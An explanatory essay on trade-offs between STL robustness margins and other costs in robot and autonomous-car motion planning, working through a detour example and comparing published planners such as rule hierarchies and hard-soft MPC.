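Suppose the robot's top speed is 1 m/s, and it must be in a bay of radius 2 around (10, 0) at some point in the first 11 seconds. The route with y = 1.5 reaches the bay's centre with half a second to spare. It scores 2 for the bay and 0.44 for the disc, so ρ = 0.44.

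The highest score among these two-leg routes is 1.48, at y ≈ 2.86, where the margin is 1.48 m both at the disc and in the bay. The path is now 11.52 m long, and the robot is still 0.52 m short of the bay's centre when time runs out. Maximizing the score makes the robot pass farther from the disc, which uses up the spare half second and leaves the robot less deep in the bay.

Maximizing the smallest of several margins typically makes them equal, because the maximizer raises the lowest margin by lowering the others for as long as it can. With a deadline of 15 seconds, the size of the bay limits the score instead, because a robot can be at most 2 m inside a bay of radius 2 m. All routes between 12.5 m and 15 m then score exactly 2, and a solver may return any of them.

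### Adding margin and cost together

A designer can include path length by maximizing λρ − (path length), where λ is the number of metres of driving that one metre of margin is worth. Lin and colleagues combined robustness with a performance term in this way when they tested two versions of the planner on recorded traffic, and one version braked harder than the other.

A sum like this can give a shorter path that violates the formula a higher score than a longer path that satisfies it. With λ = 0.2 and no deadline, driving straight through the disc's centre scores −0.2 − 10 = −10.2. The route with y = 1.5 stays out of the disc but scores 0.09 − 10.44 = −10.35. The best path for this λ cuts half a metre into the disc, and λ must exceed about 0.43 before the best path avoids it.

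A larger weight solves the problem only for this disc. With λ = 1, the best path passes 1.95 m from the disc's centre, which leaves a margin of 0.95 m. The disc's radius only subtracts a constant from the margin, so it doesn't affect which path is best. If the disc had a radius of 3 m, the robot would still pass 1.95 m from the centre, more than a metre inside its edge. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* lists this dependence on the scenario among the main drawbacks of weights.

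Minimizing a weighted sum can also exclude a compromise whatever the weight. Suppose one plan takes 10 seconds longer than necessary and has the full margin, another takes no extra time but falls 1 m short of the full margin, and a third takes 6 extra seconds and falls 0.6 m short. If each metre of missing margin counts as p seconds, the plans' weighted sums are 10, p and 6 + 0.6p. The third plan has a lower sum than the first only if p is below about 6.7, and a lower sum than the second only if p is above 15, so no value of p makes it the best of the three.

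The formula can remain a constraint, with the weight used only to rank the plans that satisfy it. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) states the control problem this way. A badly chosen λ can then produce a path that touches the disc but not one that enters it.

### Requiring a margin, or rewarding it up to a cap

Another option is to require ρ ≥ r and minimize the cost function among the plans that meet this requirement. Engineers can derive r from the deviations they measure. With r = 1, the detour is 10.91 m long, 9% longer than the direct line. If the disc has a radius of 3, keeping the same margin lengthens the path to 16.67 m. If no plan has that margin, the robot needs a fallback.

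*Optimal Planning and Control under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) requires the trajectory to satisfy the formula and minimizes a weighted sum of its length and the changes in control input. This objective does not reward margin, so in the detour example the shortest permitted path would touch the disc.

A capped score replaces ρ with the smaller of ρ and r. If the designer maximizes this score first and uses cost only to break ties, the solver returns the lowest-cost plan with a margin of at least r, if one exists. Otherwise it ignores cost, like any robustness maximizer, and returns the plan with the highest margin it can find. The robot therefore always has a plan, but that plan may violate the formula.

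When a capped margin term is added to another objective, the controller may not reach the preferred margin. Suppose it minimizes path length plus w(1 − margin)², where the second term is zero once the margin reaches 1 m. Close to 1 m, a larger margin barely reduces this penalty but still lengthens the path. The best path therefore has a margin below 1 m, 0.62 m with w = 1 and 0.95 m with w = 10.

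### Ranking the rules

If the owners can say which rules matter more but not by how much, a designer can rank the rules. The controller then compares plans by how much they violate the most important rule and considers the next rule only if the plans tie. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021) applies a ranking to learning controllers, with safety first, then the target, and then comfort, which should be maintained as often as possible without compromising the task.

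A strict ranking can be too sensitive to small differences. In an example from *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, one plan violates two rules by 3.005 and 100, and another violates them by 3.006 and 2. The first plan ranks higher because its violation of the first rule is 0.001 smaller, although it is far worse on the second rule. The paper therefore sorts violations into intervals and treats all violations in the same interval as equal. Satisfied rules add no penalty, so satisfying a rule by a larger margin does not improve a plan's rank.

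In the paper's main example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision comes first, then making progress, then staying in the lane. The collision cost is 0 or 1, the progress cost runs from 0 to 6 and the lane cost runs from 0 to 3. The planner minimizes

32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

A car that overtakes and soon returns to its lane has a progress cost of 1 and a lane cost of 1, for a weighted total of 5. A car that never leaves its lane has a progress cost of 5, for a total of 20. Although this is a weighted sum, better progress can never make up for a collision, because the two lower rules together add at most 27. The designer no longer has to tune weights for each scene but must still choose the intervals.

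*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) used the same idea earlier with a reward. Satisfying the lowest-ranked rule earns a, a number slightly above 2, the next earns a², then a³ and so on. The reward also includes the average robustness of all the rules, after scaling each to lie between −a/2 and a/2. With a = 2.01 and three rules, satisfying only the top rule earns 8.12 before the average is added, while satisfying only the other two earns 6.05. The gap of 2.07 exceeds 2.01, the most by which two averages can differ, so adding the average cannot reverse the ranking. Veer and colleagues prove this for any number of rules.

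Among plans that satisfy the same rules, the planner prefers the one with the highest average robustness, so it again increases margin without regard to comfort, efficiency or other goals. The theorem also assumes that the reward for a rule jumps at ρ = 0, but the planner needs gradients and uses a smooth curve instead. As a result, a plan that slightly violates the more important rule can get a higher reward than one that satisfies it. With two rules and a steepness of 30, which Veer and colleagues use in an illustration, a plan that scores −0.01 on the more important rule and 0.5 on the other gets a reward of 3.97, while a plan that scores 0.01 and −0.5 gets only 2.08.

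Veer and colleagues tested the planner in six simulated traffic scenes, using the same settings throughout. When a stationary car blocked the lane, the planner overtook in the next lane if there was a gap, used the shoulder if there wasn't, and stopped if its own car was slow enough. The rules covered collisions, lane lines, stop signs, orientation and speed, but none limited acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The first stage of the planner only combined accelerations of 5 m/s² and −5 m/s², and no rule rewarded a gentler choice. The ranking produced sensible manoeuvres in these scenes, and each plan took less than 0.14 seconds to compute, but Veer and colleagues did not measure how comfortable the manoeuvres were.

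The guarantees of the four methods, if the solver finds the true optimum, are as follows:

| Method | Guarantee | What someone must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No other plan is better in both margin and cost, but the plan may violate the formula | The price of a metre of margin |
| Required margin, then lowest cost | A margin of at least r, or no plan | r, and what to do without a plan |
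| Capped score, then lowest cost | A margin of r if possible, otherwise the highest margin available | r |
| Ranked rules | No sacrifice of a higher rule for a lower one, except within an interval | The order, and usually the intervals |

### Hard limits and soft preferences in driving

Manas and Paschke (2026), in *Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty*, combined hard constraints with preferences that add no penalty once met. Their simulated car must stay at least 1.5 m from other road users and below 25 m/s. The objective also penalizes clearance below 6 m and speed above 20 m/s. Other terms reward progress and discourage jerk and strong control inputs. Jerk also has a hard limit of 6 m/s³.

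They ran 50 trials in each of six highway and intersection scenarios. To separate the effects of the two layers, they also tested the planner without the soft preferences and without the hard distance limits. A run counted as successful if the car got within 5 m of its goal, reached at least half its target speed and broke no rule.

| Planner | Successful runs | Runs with a violation | Runs with a collision | Mean jerk (m/s³) | Mean smallest clearance (m) |
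|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard and soft | 99.3% | 0% | 0% | 4.04 | 5.87 |
| Hard only | 98.7% | 0% | 0% | 4.37 | 4.39 |
| Soft only | 93.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 4.09 | 5.60 |

Without the hard limits, the planner traded safety for progress. Most of the violations happened in a difficult left turn, where 38% of the runs broke a rule and 18% ended in a collision. Without the soft preferences, the car stayed safe but drove closer to others, and its jerk was 8% higher. This planner still had the jerk penalty, so the higher jerk came from removing the preferences about traffic. Perhaps a car that begins to react at 6 m can brake more gently than one that reacts only near the limit, but Manas and Paschke didn't test this.

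To give an idea of the noise, they also ran a version of the full planner that solves the same mathematical problem more slowly and so hit the time limit more often. It succeeded in 97.0% of runs, with a jerk of 4.03 m/s³ and a clearance of 6.25 m. The soft preferences added almost 1.5 m of clearance, which is well above this variation, but the difference between 98.7% and 99.3% success is not.

None of the planners maximized robustness without a cap, so the experiment supports separating limits from preferences but doesn't measure the loss from uncapped maximization. It also provides little evidence about comfort in bends, since the model had no limit on sideways acceleration. Manas and Paschke report that adding such a limit would make the car fail more often in the tight turns.

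### When no plan satisfies every rule

Sometimes the goals outside the formula should decide which rule to break. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, divide the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable ones and plan in two stages:

1. They allow each negotiable rule a violation δ, so that its robustness must be at least −δ, and find the plan with the smallest sum of violations.
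2. They allow a somewhat larger sum and look for plans that reduce the risk to each road user. This risk is the probability of a collision times its severity times the person's vulnerability.

In the second stage, the solver minimizes one risk at a time while keeping the others below various limits. It keeps only the Pareto-optimal plans, those for which no other plan is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

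In one of the two simulated scenes, a car is waiting at a red light when an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. The rules forbid the emergency lane and require a safe distance from the vehicle and from a cyclist. The first stage moves the car only slightly into the emergency lane, because this minimizes the total violation. The second stage accelerates and steers farther into the lane, which violates the lane rule more but gets the car out of the way sooner. The smallest loss of robustness is not the safest choice here, because the sum counts a metre in the wrong lane the same as a metre of missing clearance, though their consequences differ greatly.

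The method still depends on human choices. Staying on the drivable surface is the only non-negotiable requirement, so the controller can trade even the distance to a pedestrian against other goals. The vulnerability factor is 0.91 for a pedestrian, 0.40 for a car and 0.30 for an ambulance. The controller picks the Pareto-optimal plan closest to what a standard controller would do, and Wu and Lyu mention learning this choice as future work. They present the two scenes as illustrations, without statistics over repeated runs.

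### How much maximization costs in practice

Few published experiments compare the jerk, travel time or energy use of a controller that maximizes robustness with those of one that does not. Ilyes and colleagues measured path lengths, but all three of their controllers maximized some form of robustness. The detour example shows that the penalty for maximizing robustness can grow without limit, but not how large it is on typical tasks.

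Work outside STL suggests that the effect of added margin on other goals varies widely. *Parsimonious disturbance-aware minimum-time planning with parametric uncertainty* (2026) plans the fastest drive through a section of track while keeping the car below the limit of its tyres' grip. This raised the median time from 10.50 seconds to between 10.62 and 10.67 seconds, an increase of less than 2%, and reduced steering effort. Margin and smoothness can therefore improve together, at least when the plan without margin is at the physical limit.

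At the other extreme, *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) describes a public transport timetable service. In tests on real data, strictly robust routes took much too long to be useful in practice. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on humanitarian logistics, attributes such differences to the network. Protection against a blockage adds little to the journey when a second route runs almost parallel to the first, but it adds a lot when the only alternative is a long way round.

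### When extra margin is good insurance

Maximizing robustness is easiest to defend when nobody knows how large the disturbances will be. A required margin of 0.3 m is too small if the robot drifts by 0.5 m, and an engineer with no data can't rule that out. Choosing the plan with the largest margin also does no harm when the plans do equally well on the other goals.

Even a rough estimate of the risk helps in deciding how much margin to add. Suppose a robot on the edge of the disc has a 10% chance of a collision, and every 0.2 m of margin halves that chance. The first metre reduces it to 0.3% and the second to about 0.01%. The third metre lengthens every trip from 12.5 m to 16.67 m and prevents about one collision per 10,000 trips. The owners might accept the longer trips if the disc contains people, but probably not if it contains cardboard boxes, even though the robustness score is the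 same in both cases.

The owners may know how much they can give up on other goals better than they know what could go wrong. They can then limit that loss and maximize the margin within the limit. The timetable researchers turned to a method of this kind, called light robustness, which usually limits how much worse a robust solution may be than the best ordinary one. With a limit of 10% extra length, the detour gets a margin of 1.08 m. Maximization is then useful, because the limit accounts for the goals that the formula omits.

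In *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2026) compute the largest disturbance a controller can withstand under a given input limit, and the smallest input limit that suffices for a given disturbance. They can also optimize a combination of the two, with weights chosen by the designer. Their measure of effort is the largest input the controller needs, so it helps an engineer choose a motor but doesn't measure the energy the robot uses.

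*Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) argues that adaptive methods can generally outperform robust ones if more data or knowledge about the disturbances is available, and counts this lost opportunity as a drawback of robustness. For the robot, measuring its drift for a week may be better than accepting an extra metre on every trip.

### Writing comfort into the formula

A designer could instead add comfort to the formula, for example by requiring the size of the jerk to stay below 2 m/s³. This turns a preference into a threshold, because passengers prefer a jerk of 0.5 m/s³ to one of 1.9 m/s³, but both satisfy the condition. Lowering the jerk raises the robustness score only if jerk has the smallest margin of all the requirements. Otherwise, the solver may return the rougher plan.

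A comfort threshold can also lengthen a car's stopping distance in an emergency. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 25 m if it reaches full braking at once. If its jerk can't exceed 6 m/s³, the limit that Manas and Paschke use, it needs more than a second to reach full braking and stops in about 38 m. Ranking comfort below safety lets the controller give up comfort when safety requires it.

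Choosing the threshold is hard too, since comfort depends on the situation and people seldom say what they find comfortable. In *DRIVE* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues learn this from recorded traffic. Their model assigns each change in a car's motion a penalty, which is low for changes that human drivers often make. The planner minimizes travel time, among other goals, but allows only changes with a penalty of at most 0.05, a cutoff that the designers chose rather than learned from the recordings.
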